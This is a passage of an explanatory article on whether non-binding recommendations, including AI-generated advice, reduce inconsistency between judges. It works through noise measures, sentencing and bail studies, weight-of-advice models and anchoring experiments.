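# Can non-binding AI recommendations make judicial decisions more consistent?

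## What is inconsistency between judges, and how is it measured?

Judicial inconsistency is the tendency of courts to decide like cases differently. For example, two people with the same record who commit the same kind of burglary in the same city may receive different sentences, one a year in prison and the other probation, because a clerk sent their files to different judges. Governments have tried to reduce this inconsistency with binding rules, appeals and non-binding recommendations. A non-binding recommendation shows the judge what other judges did in similar cases, a suggested range, a statistical estimate of risk, or a decision proposed by a computer model, but leaves the judge free to decide otherwise. The outcome or range it provides for comparison is called a benchmark. How much such recommendations can improve consistency depends on how much judges differ without them, and why.

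### Which differences the law permits

Spread is the distance between decisions in similar cases. Some spread is legitimate. TRAC, a research project that publishes data on American federal courts, cautions in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* that differences between judges are not the same as unwarranted disparity, because a just sentence requires discretion to weigh the whole case. Disparity is unwarranted when no legally relevant difference between the cases explains it.

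That definition leaves open which differences are relevant. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) treats race as the clearest example of an impermissible ground and physical appearance as an irrelevant one. People disagree about other factors. Many would spare a mother of young children from prison, but her duties at home have no clear link to the purposes of sentencing under American law, and a childless offender who committed the same crime might call the leniency unfair. Local conditions raise the same problem. If a town with a run of car thefts punishes car theft more heavily than its neighbors do, it may have a good reason, or its court may just be harsher.

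Judges may also hold different but lawful views of what a sentence is for. In a 1979 survey, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, asked American federal judges what they hoped to achieve with the sentence in each of sixteen hypothetical cases. A majority named the same goal in only three cases. In the others, the judges split between deterring the public, deterring the offender, rehabilitation, keeping the offender off the streets and retribution. Each judge may be acting within the law, yet the offender's sentence depends on which judge gets the case. Hofer and his coauthors count that result as unwarranted, as does most research on consistency.

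### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The current name for unwanted variation in judgments, "noise", comes from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). The book distinguishes noise, which scatters judgments, from bias, which pushes them all in one direction. It also divides noise into kinds, which an invented case can illustrate.

A 22-year-old man with no criminal record breaks into a shop at night. Three judges in one courthouse, Adams, Baker and Clark, each sentence him based on the same case file. The burglary is of average seriousness for that courthouse, where the average sentence is 24 months.

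| Judge | Average over all cases (months) | Sentence for the burglary (months) | Burglary compared with the judge's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Baker | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| Clark | 18 | 21 | +3 |
| Mean | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Level noise is the difference in the judges' average severity. Adams's sentences are on average a year longer than Clark's. If the judges differed only in average severity, Adams would give the burglar 30 months, Baker 24 and Clark 18. But Baker gives him the lightest sentence of the three, despite being harsher than Clark on average. Perhaps Baker is lenient with young first offenders and harsh with fraudsters. Such differences in how judges rank cases are pattern noise. Now suppose that Adams decided the case twice, giving 36 months at the end of a long Friday and 30 on a quiet morning, so that the 33 in the table is an average. The difference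 between those two sentences is occasion noise.

Two standard measures put a size on all this. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean; the three burglary sentences lie 9, 6 and 3 months from 24, which makes a variance of (81 + 36 + 9) / 3 = 42. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the figure back into months, here about 6.5. Variances have the convenient property that they add up. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, gives the rule:

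system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the example, the level part is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24 and the pattern part is (9 + 36 + 9) / 3 = 18, for a total of 42. The rule holds on average over many cases, but often not in a single case. In this scheme, occasion noise is part of pattern noise. Researchers can separate the two only if the same judge decides the same case more than once, which almost never happens in a real court.

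For that reason, the evidence on occasion noise is indirect and partly disputed. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the best-known finding, by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, that favorable parole rulings became less common as a session went on and recovered after the judges had eaten. It also cites the rebuttal by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who attributed much of the pattern to the nonrandom order of cases. Eren and Mocan found that juveniles in Louisiana received longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win.

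### Why courts can differ while each is consistent

Noise can arise even when every judge is consistent. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes that two judges who apply different fixed rules will disagree without any randomness. Whole courts can differ in the same way. Judges in one courthouse work with the same prosecutors and learn the usual local sentences from one another. They may come to agree almost perfectly without learning from their daily work that a court 200 miles away gives sentences half as long. The total variance in a country's sentences is the variance within courts plus the variance between them, so a reform that removed every disagreement inside each courthouse would leave the variance between courts unchanged.

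The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2020) measures that second part across the 94 federal judicial districts. For each of 340,188 cases from 2005 to 2017, the Commission calculated the percentage by which the sentence differed from the guideline minimum, which is the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. A sentence of 39 months where the minimum was 63 months counts as −38.1%. The Commission averaged these percentages by district, separately for each major type of offense, because some districts see mostly immigration cases and others mostly drug cases. For drug trafficking cases from October 2011 to September 2017, sentences in the average district were 16.3% below the minimum. The standard deviation among districts was 11.2 percentage points, and the harshest and mildest districts were 57.3 points apart. Some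 districts stayed near the same end of the scale from one period to the next, which suggests settled local practice more than chance.

The gap between the highest and lowest values is easy to understand, but it depends on only two courts. An earlier Commission study therefore highlighted the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the values.

### How researchers isolate the judge

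A judge's average sentence may be high only because the judge receives more serious cases. Many courthouses assign cases at random, so over several hundred cases each judge should receive a similar mix, and a lasting difference in average sentences comes from the judge. Hofer and his coauthors call this difference the "primary judge effect" and describe it as the tip of the iceberg, because it captures only level noise. A judge who is hard on robbers and soft on fraudsters can have the same average as a colleague with the opposite leanings, even though the two would disagree about nearly every defendant.

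The method also requires that the judges being compared could have been randomly assigned the same cases. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, point out that a court may assign some kinds of cases, such as those with minors, to particular judges, and that two judges whose terms never overlapped could not have been assigned the same case. Cases are not randomly assigned between courts. An experimenter can also randomly choose which judges receive advice, as a bail study in Philadelphia did.

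Researchers can measure pattern noise, which judges' average sentences don't show, by giving many judges the same written cases, or vignettes. Clancy and colleagues gave federal judges sixteen short cases of bank robbery or fraud and analyzed the answers of 208 judges. The average prison term was seven years, and Sibony and Sunstein, in their summary of *Noise*, put the gap between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years. The features of the case accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 21%. Another 22.8% came from judges reacting differently to particular features. Half of that came from the offense alone, because judges disagreed about how a fraud compares with a bank robbery. Pattern noise was therefore at least as large as level noise in this survey. For the length of supervision after release, the features of the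 case explained 1% of the variance and the judge's general tendency explained 55%.

A vignette leaves out most of what happens in a courtroom. Each of these cases consisted of seven facts. Clancy and colleagues offer their figures as indicators of disagreement, not measurements of real sentences.

A newer approach fits a separate statistical model to each judge's past decisions and compares the models. It can find pattern differences in real cases if the court's records contain what the judge relied on. Not all researchers who use this approach see the differences as a fault. *The Judge Variable* (2025), for example, treats them as a stable and predictable feature of individual judges.

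### Bail hearings in Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of this kind. It examines how magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, decide whether people accused of misdemeanors (less serious crimes) may go home before trial. Since a 2019 court settlement, most of these defendants leave jail soon after booking, without a hearing. Six categories still go before a magistrate, including domestic violence, repeat drunk driving and new offenses by people already awaiting trial. After hearing from the prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate either grants a personal bond, which is a promise to return that costs nothing in advance, or sets a secured bond, which the defendant must pay or find someone to guarantee before leaving jail.

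After cleaning the county's records for 2020 to early 2025, the researchers had 22,361 cases and modeled 21 magistrates. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases. For each magistrate, the researchers built decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about things like age, earlier warrants and type of charge. In about 18% of cases, every good tree for that magistrate failed to predict the decision. The researchers read the files of 100 of these cases and found mistakes on forms, criminal records from other counties and details missing from the database, such as how violent an assault had been. After they set aside all the unexplained cases, a tree at most five questions deep reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 magistrates.

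Most magistrates thus followed something like a rule, but the rules differed. Age mattered in the models of all 21, while the other important factors varied between magistrates. Trees that fitted one magistrate's decisions with an error rate of about 6% did far worse on the decisions of two colleagues. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of one pair of magistrates made opposite predictions 94% of the time. This comparison uses predictions because no two magistrates decided the same case.

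To get closer to actual outcomes, the researchers matched cases in threes: one case, a similar case before the same magistrate, and another before a different magistrate. They drew about 1,000 such triplets for each pair. Similar cases ended the same way 76% of the time before the same magistrate and about 55% of the time before different magistrates.

Setting aside the unpredictable cases probably makes each magistrate look more consistent than he or she is. The researchers describe 55% as close to random guessing, which is right if the two outcomes are equally common. But two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree about 71% of the time, so the 55% is hard to interpret alone. The 21-point gap between the figures is better evidence, because both come from the same triplets. Differences between the magistrates' caseloads may explain part of that gap, since a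 model given only the case could identify the magistrate 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance.

Before a hearing, the county's Pretrial Services office interviews the defendant and recommends for or against a personal bond. The study left out cases in which the office recommended release and the magistrate approved it on paper, so it covers the more contested cases. In those, these magistrates' decisions varied widely even though they had the office's non-binding recommendations.

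### Asylum decisions

The starkest figures come from American immigration courts, which decide whether people who fear persecution abroad may stay. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases over six years, while another in the same court granted it in 97.1%. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

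These are the extremes of large courts, and the judges' caseloads may differ. Auerbach and Sobel tried to correct for both problems using applications filed between 2007 and 2014. They compared each judge only with colleagues who were sitting on the day of the applicant's first hearing, and estimated how often the two would have reached the same outcome. Nobody observes how the second judge would have decided, and it can't be worked out from grant rates, because two judges who each grant half their cases might agree always or never. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions. Across the sixteen largest courts, it lies between 63% and 88%, and their preferred figure is 78%. They conclude that earlier work overstated the inconsistency.

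Their measure is lenient, however. It counts every case that ended without a grant as the same outcome, though most of those cases were withdrawn, abandoned or closed in some other way, and only 10.3% of all cases ended in a denial. Agreement is also high where grants are rare, even if judges decide at random. In West Los Angeles, where the grant rate was 8.8%, judges granting asylum at random at that rate would agree 84% of the time. Auerbach and Sobel do not subtract this chance agreement, arguing that real judges respond to the same facts and do not draw lots. In New York, where judges granted 55.8% of applications, estimated agreement falls to roughly 60% if the judges respond only to what the records contain, and six of the twenty busiest judges differed greatly from their peers.

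Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to better judging. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 judges resigned or were fired in under two years. At the June 2026 grant rate of 5.5%, two judges deciding at random would agree in about 90% of cases. A narrower spread between judges therefore doesn't prove that their decisions are more accurate, and any test of AI advice also has to track the average outcome.

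### The kinds of advice

Courts use five main kinds of advice. Following it is adherence, and deciding otherwise is an override.

| Advice | What the judge sees | What "non-binding" means |
|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes | Results of similar earlier cases, often as an average or a distribution | The judge may find the present case different or disregard the figures |
| Guideline range | A lowest and a highest sentence for a given offense and record | The judge may go outside the range, but may have to consider it first |
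| Risk score | The estimated chance that a defendant will miss court or offend again | The judge chooses how much the risk should count |
| Recommended decision | A proposed outcome, from an official or a model | The judge may order something else |
| Generated draft | A judgment, with reasons, that a language model has written | The judge may rewrite or discard the text, and answers for whatever he or she signs |

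Judges who are free to reject advice can still be required to consider it or to explain some of their decisions. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005 but still directs judges to treat the guideline range as the "benchmark" and "starting point". In Harris County, a magistrate must give reasons for a secured bond but not for a personal bond. Overriding a recommendation to release someone therefore takes more work than overriding a recommendation to hold them.

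Risk scores leave the judge the most to do, because they provide only a probability. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American instrument, turns nine facts about a defendant into points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, stress that the judge may know things the score omits and may care about aims it does not address, such as retribution. They report that judges often override such tools. An AI-generated draft leaves the judge the least to do, because it supplies both the result and the reasoning. Language models can also recommend different sentences for the same case.

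## How can advice that nobody must follow narrow the spread?

Advice can bring judges closer together even if none of them adopts it. It is enough that each judge moves part of the way toward the same number. Psychologists describe this movement as a weighted average:

final decision = (1 − w) × own view + w × advice

The weight of advice, w, runs from 0 for a judge who ignores the advice to 1 for a judge who adopts it. If a judge intends to give 36 months, sees a benchmark of 24 and settles on 32.4, the judge has moved 3.6 months toward a benchmark 12 months away, so w is 3.6/12, or 0.3.

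Experimenters measure w by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and asking again. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making numerical forecasts moved on average 41% of the way toward a personal AI system's recommendation and 44% toward a human expert's. A second calculation, which gave more weight to rounds where the forecast and the advice were far apart, put w at 0.55 for the expert. The estimate depends partly on the method of calculation, and forecasters in an experiment do not carry a judge's responsibility, so 0.3 is a cautious assumption for a worked example.

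The formula also assumes that the judge has formed a view before seeing the advice. If the judge sees the advice first, anchoring may pull the judge's own view toward it, and the measured weight then understates the advice's influence.

### When every judge gives the advice the same weight

Suppose three judges would sentence the same burglar to 12, 24 and 36 months. The average is 24 and the variance is 96. All three then see the same advice and give it the same weight. The last term of the formula, w × advice, is identical in all three decisions, so it cancels out of the difference between any two sentences. Each gap shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size. The standard deviation is also multiplied by (1 − w), and the variance by (1 − w)².

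| | No advice | Advice 24, w = 0.3 | Advice 12, w = 0.3 | Advice 12, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild judge | 12 | 15.6 | 12 | 12 |
| Middle judge | 24 | 24 | 20.4 | 18 |
| Harsh judge | 36 | 32.4 | 28.8 | 36 |
| Average | 24 | 24 | 20.4 | 22 |
| Variance | 96 | 47 | 47 | 104 |

When w is 0.3, the variance falls by about half, from 96 to 47, while the standard deviation falls by 30%, from 9.8 months to 6.9. The same change therefore looks larger in a study that reports variance than in one that reports standard deviation.

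Moving partway toward a benchmark reduces level, pattern and occasion noise alike, because it shrinks every difference in the judges' own views. It also shrinks differences that the law permits. With a benchmark of 24 months for all shop burglaries, a judge who would have given 12 months to a teenager who took food and 36 to a former employee who planned the theft for weeks would now give 15.6 and 32.4. A benchmark avoids shrinking these legitimate differences only if it distinguishes the cases that the law distinguishes.

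### When the weights or the advice differ

The effect on variance depends on which judges use the advice as well as on how many do. In the last column of the table, the mild and middle judges give the advice a weight of 0.5 and the harsh judge ignores it. The mild judge already agrees with the advice and stays at 12. The middle judge drops to 18, further from the harsh judge, and the variance rises from 96 to 104. If the mild judge, rather than the harsh one, had ignored the advice, the sentences would have been 12, 18 and 24, with a variance of 24.

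A more general rule covers weights that vary between judges but have nothing to do with how severe each judge is. Call the average weight w and the variance of the weights v. Then:

new variance = ((1 − w)² + v) × old variance + v × (average own view − advice)²

If the average weight is 0.3 and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, advice of 24 reduces the variance to 51, and advice of 12 reduces it to 57. Unequal weights add more variance when the advice is far from what judges would decide on their own. Such weights are also realistic, since the American Constitution Society (2018) reported "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed risk assessments.

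The advice may also vary, for example when a language model recommends different sentences for the same file. If those recommendations have a standard deviation of 12 months and each judge sees a different one at random, they add w² × 144, or about 13, to the variance, so the variance falls to 60 instead of 47.

### Two courts and two benchmarks

Under the same formula, a benchmark's effect on differences between courts depends on whose past decisions go into it. Two courts might have average sentences of 18 and 30 months for similar burglaries. If each court's judges see only their own court's average, the averages don't change (for the first court, 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 18 = 18), and the courts stay 12 months apart. If both see a shared benchmark of 24 months, their averages become 19.8 and 28.2 months, which are 8.4 months apart.

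Local benchmarks still narrow the spread inside each court. Suppose the variance is 96 within each court and 36 between the two courts, so the variance between courts is 27% of the total. With local benchmarks and a weight of 0.3, the variance within courts falls to 47. The variance between them stays at 36, which is now 43% of the total.

A shared benchmark narrows the gap by shortening the harsher court's sentences and lengthening the milder court's. In this example, the milder court's sentences become 1.8 months longer, which some people would consider a drawback of the reform.

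### Consistency and correctness

Advice of 24 and advice of 12 narrow the spread among the three judges equally, but advice of 12 lowers their average sentence to 20.4 months. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the sentence should have been. For any correct answer, the average squared error of the judges has two parts:

average squared error = variance + (average decision − correct answer)²

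If the correct sentence is 24 months, the average squared error without advice is 96. Good advice of 24 months reduces it to 47. Even bad advice of 12 months reduces it to 60, because the smaller scatter lowers the error more than the shift in the average sentence raises it. But if the correct sentence is 36 months, advice of 12 months raises the error from 240 to 290, although the variance falls by the same amount.

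Researchers usually cannot calculate the error in real sentencing, because nobody knows the correct answer. Three of the judges in the High Court of Australia's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Dalgliesh (a pseudonym)* (2017) wrote that no single sentence is just in all the circumstances, though a sentence can be clearly unjust. In that case, consistency conflicted with correctness. A man had pleaded guilty to incest with his partner's 13-year-old daughter, who became pregnant. He received three and a half years on that charge, out of a maximum of 25. The state of Victoria requires judges to consider current sentencing practices, and its Court of Appeal looked at 12 earlier cases involving pregnancy, with sentences of four to seven years. It dismissed the prosecution's appeal because the sentence, though extremely lenient, was not wholly outside the range.

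Yet the Court of Appeal also concluded that the range was too low. According to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Judgment handed down in DPP v Dalgliesh (a pseudonym)*, the appeal judges thought about seven years was right for a related charge without a pregnancy, and significantly more for this one, but felt constrained by "the requirements of consistency". The High Court of Australia held that this was an error, because current sentencing practice is one factor among several and does not control the outcome. No computer was involved, but a benchmark calculated from the same past cases would have shown judges the same low range.

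### Why judges give optional advice any weight

Advice can narrow the spread partly by giving judges information, since a benchmark can summarize thousands of cases, more than any judge remembers. If the judge's view and the advice are independent, unbiased estimates of the same thing, the weight on the advice, w, that minimizes the expected squared error is the variance of the judge's own estimate divided by the sum of both variances. If the two estimates are equally reliable, w should be 0.5. A judge who is less sure should move further toward the advice, though one who already knows everything it contains should not move at all.

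Judges may also want to decide as their colleagues do. A judge might prefer a 36-month sentence but think it unfair for a defendant to serve an extra year because of which judge was randomly assigned. This judge would find the benchmark useful because other judges are using it too. It would serve that purpose equally well if it were wrong, as long as every judge saw it.

The third reason is that judges can be blamed for rejecting advice, even though they are legally free to reject it. If a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm recommended holding, and the defendant then commits a crime, critics can use the recommendation against the judge. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics argued, among other things, that the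 bail did not fit the risk assessment.

### A model of the cost of departing

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out what such a cost does to decisions. Their model begins with a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial, without any advice. Jailing someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime has a cost, c₁. Releasing someone who then misses court or offends has another cost, c₂. If the judge puts the probability of trouble at p, the expected cost of release is p × c₂ and the expected cost of jail is (1 − p) × c₁. The judge should release the defendant if p is no higher than the point where the two are equal:

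threshold without advice = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a mistaken release is four times as bad as a mistaken jailing, c₁ is 1, c₂ is 4 and the threshold is 20%.

An algorithm now recommends release or jail. It may have found patterns in a large database, while the judge may have learned something from the defendant's answers in court. The judge uses the recommendation to revise p, which on its own makes decisions better or at least no worse. But the judge also expects to pay a personal price for a mistake made against the advice. This price is d₂ if the judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail and trouble follows, and d₁ if the judge jails a defendant against a recommendation to release and the defendant would have behaved well. The thresholds become:

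after a recommendation to jail: c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d₂)

after a recommendation to release: (c₁ + d₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + d₁)

Suppose a mistake is twice as bad for the judge when it goes against the recommendation, so that d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 4. The threshold for jailing is then 11% after a recommendation to jail and 33% after a recommendation to release. If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 15% after taking everything into account, including the recommendation, the judge should release the defendant on the merits, since 15% is below 20%. But after a recommendation to jail, the judge jails the defendant because 15% is above 11%.

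McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for assuming a personal penalty. The first is institutional pressure, such as the fear of an audit or a public outcry. This penalty is probably larger for mistaken releases than for mistaken detentions, because a release that goes wrong is visible, while nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The second reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. If the judge treats the recommended action as the starting point and counts losses from it twice as heavily as gains, the extra penalties are exactly the 1 and 4 in the example.

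In the model, the larger the penalty, the more often the judge follows the advice, and if it is large enough, the judge departs only when certain of being right. Decisions get worse because the judge stops acting on knowledge that the algorithm lacks, and they can even be worse than with no recommendation. The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases and disappears when the judge is sure. A possible remedy in the model is to give the more distorting recommendation less often, or to give none in borderline cases.

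These results assume that the judge and the algorithm's designer agree on how bad each mistake is. If they disagree, McLaughlin and Spiess note, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions by the designer's standard. This matters for consistency because judges who weigh the two mistakes differently will differ in severity. Pressure to follow one recommendation can reduce those differences, but it also leaves some of each judge's knowledge unused.

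### A test in Kentucky

The model shows what would happen if judges faced consequences for departing from a recommendation, but not whether they do. Albright found a way to separate the effect of such consequences from the effect of information. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail could already hear from a court officer whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the same risk calculation but recommended that judges require no money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. If recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, their decisions should not have changed. But judges should have become more lenient toward those two groups if a recommendation reduces the blame they face for a release that goes wrong.

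Using about 131,000 cases, Albright compared defendants at low or moderate risk with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups. Some of that rise may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had been using it in about 80% of cases before then. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges learned nothing new about them from the risk level.

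This is good evidence that a recommendation has an effect beyond the prediction behind it, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. The recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have been deferring to lawmakers. Others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

### Yes-or-no decisions

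A judge can shorten a sentence from 36 months to 32.4, but must either detain someone or not. Advice about detention may shift the judge's opinion slightly without changing the decision, or push it past a threshold and reverse the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, therefore describe how the same person would decide the same case with a recommendation to say yes, a recommendation to say no, and no recommendation. They set aside perverse responses, such as always doing the opposite of the advice. The person then either ignores the advice, deciding the same way in all three situations, or complies with it.

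Advice changes the outcome only if the judge follows it and would otherwise have decided the opposite. In the experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people therefore saw advice only when it contradicted their first choice. In a trial run, none of ten students had changed a choice that the advice confirmed. The natural replacement for w is the share of disagreements with the advice in which the person switches. McLaughlin and Spiess caution that compliance can depend on the whole pattern of recommendations. A judge may react differently to a system that recommends detention for nearly everyone than to one that rarely recommends it.

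If all judges give the recommendation equal weight, the spread of their sentence lengths always narrows, but the spread of their yes-or-no decisions may not. Suppose 90% of judges would detain a certain defendant, so two judges chosen at random would disagree 18% of the time. If the system recommends release and 30% of the judges who would have detained the defendant switch, 63% still detain and two random judges disagree 47% of the time. Nearly nine in ten of the judges who would have detained the defendant would have to switch before disagreement fell below 18%. If the system instead recommended detention and 30% of the lenient judges switched, disagreement would drop to 13%.

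Advice makes judges more consistent when it matches the majority view, but can divide them when it doesn't. Kentucky's law went against existing practice by recommending no money bail in 90% of cases, when only 32% had ended that way before. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4 points, whereas the law covered scores below 14. A legislature may have good reasons to push for such a change, but it should not expect judges to agree more at first.

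### Recalculating the benchmark

A benchmark needs updating as laws and crimes change, and the new data will include decisions that the old benchmark influenced. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes this kind of feedback loop, usually called performative prediction, in which predictions that support decisions affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a special case in which new models are trained on data that earlier models helped to produce.

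The benchmark's effect depends on whether it changes judges' own views or only their decisions. If the three judges who would give 12, 24 and 36 months start with a mistaken benchmark of 12 and never change their own views, their average sentence is 20.4 months in the first year. When each year's average becomes the next year's benchmark, the average rises to 22.9 in the second year and 23.7 in the third. It approaches 24, the average without advice, so the initial mistake fades. The variance falls to 47 in the first year and stays there.

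If each judge starts every year from the sentence he or she gave the year before, the variance falls from 47 in the first year to 23 in the second, 11 in the third, and below 3 by the fifth. The average stays at 20.4 months. The judges come to agree closely on a sentence whose length is partly due to a mistake in the first benchmark. Their growing agreement would look like growing evidence for that sentence, although their decisions increasingly repeat earlier ones. A new judge who favored 36 months would seem more extreme every year.

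*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. In groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich answered questions about geography and crime statistics, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or, in a control condition, nothing about the others. They earned money for accuracy and nothing for agreeing. When they saw the others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's overall error barely changed. The students nevertheless became more confident.

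Judges do not answer the same question five times in a row, and appeals, new laws and lawyers' arguments can all give them outside information. But these corrections may be slow. Victoria raised the maximum penalty for incest from 20 to 25 years in 1997. Two decades later, the High Court of Australia found that the range of sentences applied in *Dalgliesh* still barely reflected the maximum, if at all.

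## Do judges anchor on advice or over-rely on it when they may refuse it?

If a system suggests 24 months for a burglary and the judge gives 24 months, the sentence alone doesn't show why the judge chose it. The judge may have been unsure of the right sentence and have known that the system summarizes thousands of earlier cases, in which case moving toward its figure is reasonable reliance. Or the judge may have settled near 24 only because that number was in mind, and would have settled near 40 if a typing error had turned it into 42. This is anchoring, the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later numerical judgment, even when the number carries no information. A third possibility is automation bias, which means following automated advice in place of checking other available evidence. For example, the judge may have accepted the figure without opening the file, which shows that the system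 counted another man's convictions. Finally, the judge may have disagreed with the advice but feared the blame for rejecting it, as in the model by McLaughlin and Spiess.

### What an adherence rate leaves out

Courts can easily count how often judges follow advice, but the count doesn't show why. Suppose a judge decides 70 of 100 bail cases as a system recommends. The judge might have decided 65 of those the same way without the advice, in which case it changed five decisions, or only 30, in which case it changed 40.

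The rate also doesn't show which advice the judge rejected. Suppose 80 of the 100 recommendations are right, and two judges, Davis and Evans, each follow 70.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 68 | 2 | 86 |
| Evans | 52 | 18 | 54 |

Davis and Evans both override the system in 30% of cases. The system alone would have been right in 80 of the 100 cases. Davis does better than that, but Evans repeats 18 of the system's 20 mistakes and adds 28 new ones.

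Researchers therefore need to see what people do when advice is arbitrary, wrong or randomly varied. If a number rolled on a pair of dice changes the sentence a judge gives, the judge can't have been relying on information in that number. If people repeat a system's error when the case file contradicts it, they have stopped checking the system's advice. If chance determines which of two equally good recommendations a judge sees, any lasting difference in outcomes comes from the recommendation.

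### Sentences and dice

The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a general-knowledge question rather than a court case. As Englich (2006) recounts in *Blind or Biased?*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates.

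Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack applied the method to German criminal law in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one experiment, a journalist asked legal professionals whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. In another, practicing judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The file contained a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and the researchers told participants that this number was random. The participants said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

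The practicing judges only read that the number was random, and some of them might not have believed it. In the last experiment, the participants, who were junior lawyers with some experience of criminal courts, therefore produced the number themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Although 79% of them described the resulting demand as irrelevant to their decision, those who threw a nine again gave longer sentences.

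The usual measure of such effects is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists values of 0.83 for the journalist's question, 0.71 for the announced random number and 0.80 for the dice. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.80 means that a random person from the high group gives a longer sentence than a random person from the low group about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

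However, the samples were small, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. For the 39 judges and prosecutors, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from almost zero to about 1.4, so the effect could be trivial or very large. Englich reports that across these studies, experienced judges were as susceptible to anchoring as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their answers.

### Damages, caps and giraffes

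In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) tested over 600 judges in three countries with hypothetical cases. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to answer in months instead of years. They awarded more in damages when they knew of a legal cap on the amount. Their sentences for the same crimes depended on which case they had decided first. Their awards also shifted when a plaintiff mentioned a sum that someone had won on a television court show.

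These effects varied in size. In figures compiled by Bystranowski and colleagues, the cap had an effect of 0.46 on 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 on 58 American ones. The television award had an effect of 0.33 when the sum was low. When the sum was high, the effect was 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that judges have a fair sense of how serious a case is but no stable way to turn that sense into a number. They draw on experiments by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, in which people gave a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just estimated the weight of a raccoon. Estimates of the giraffe's height did not change, so people still pictured the same large animal but had a different sense of what counts as a large number of pounds. Under a rival theory, an anchor changes what people think about, so a judge who considers a nine-month demand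 recalls the facts that would support nine months. Bystranowski and colleagues find that the evidence does not settle which theory is right.

The harm from anchoring on a benchmark depends on what the benchmark changes. If judges agree about how serious a case is and differ mainly in how many months they give for it, a shared benchmark gives them a common scale, and anchoring on it could remove some unwarranted disparity. If the benchmark instead changes which facts a judge notices, the judge may miss the features that make a case unusual.

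### The pooled evidence

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of damages and sentences, with 6,372 lay participants and 2,177 legal professionals, counting 244 law students as professionals. Some studies compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none. Others compared a high anchor with a low one, which usually produces a larger difference.

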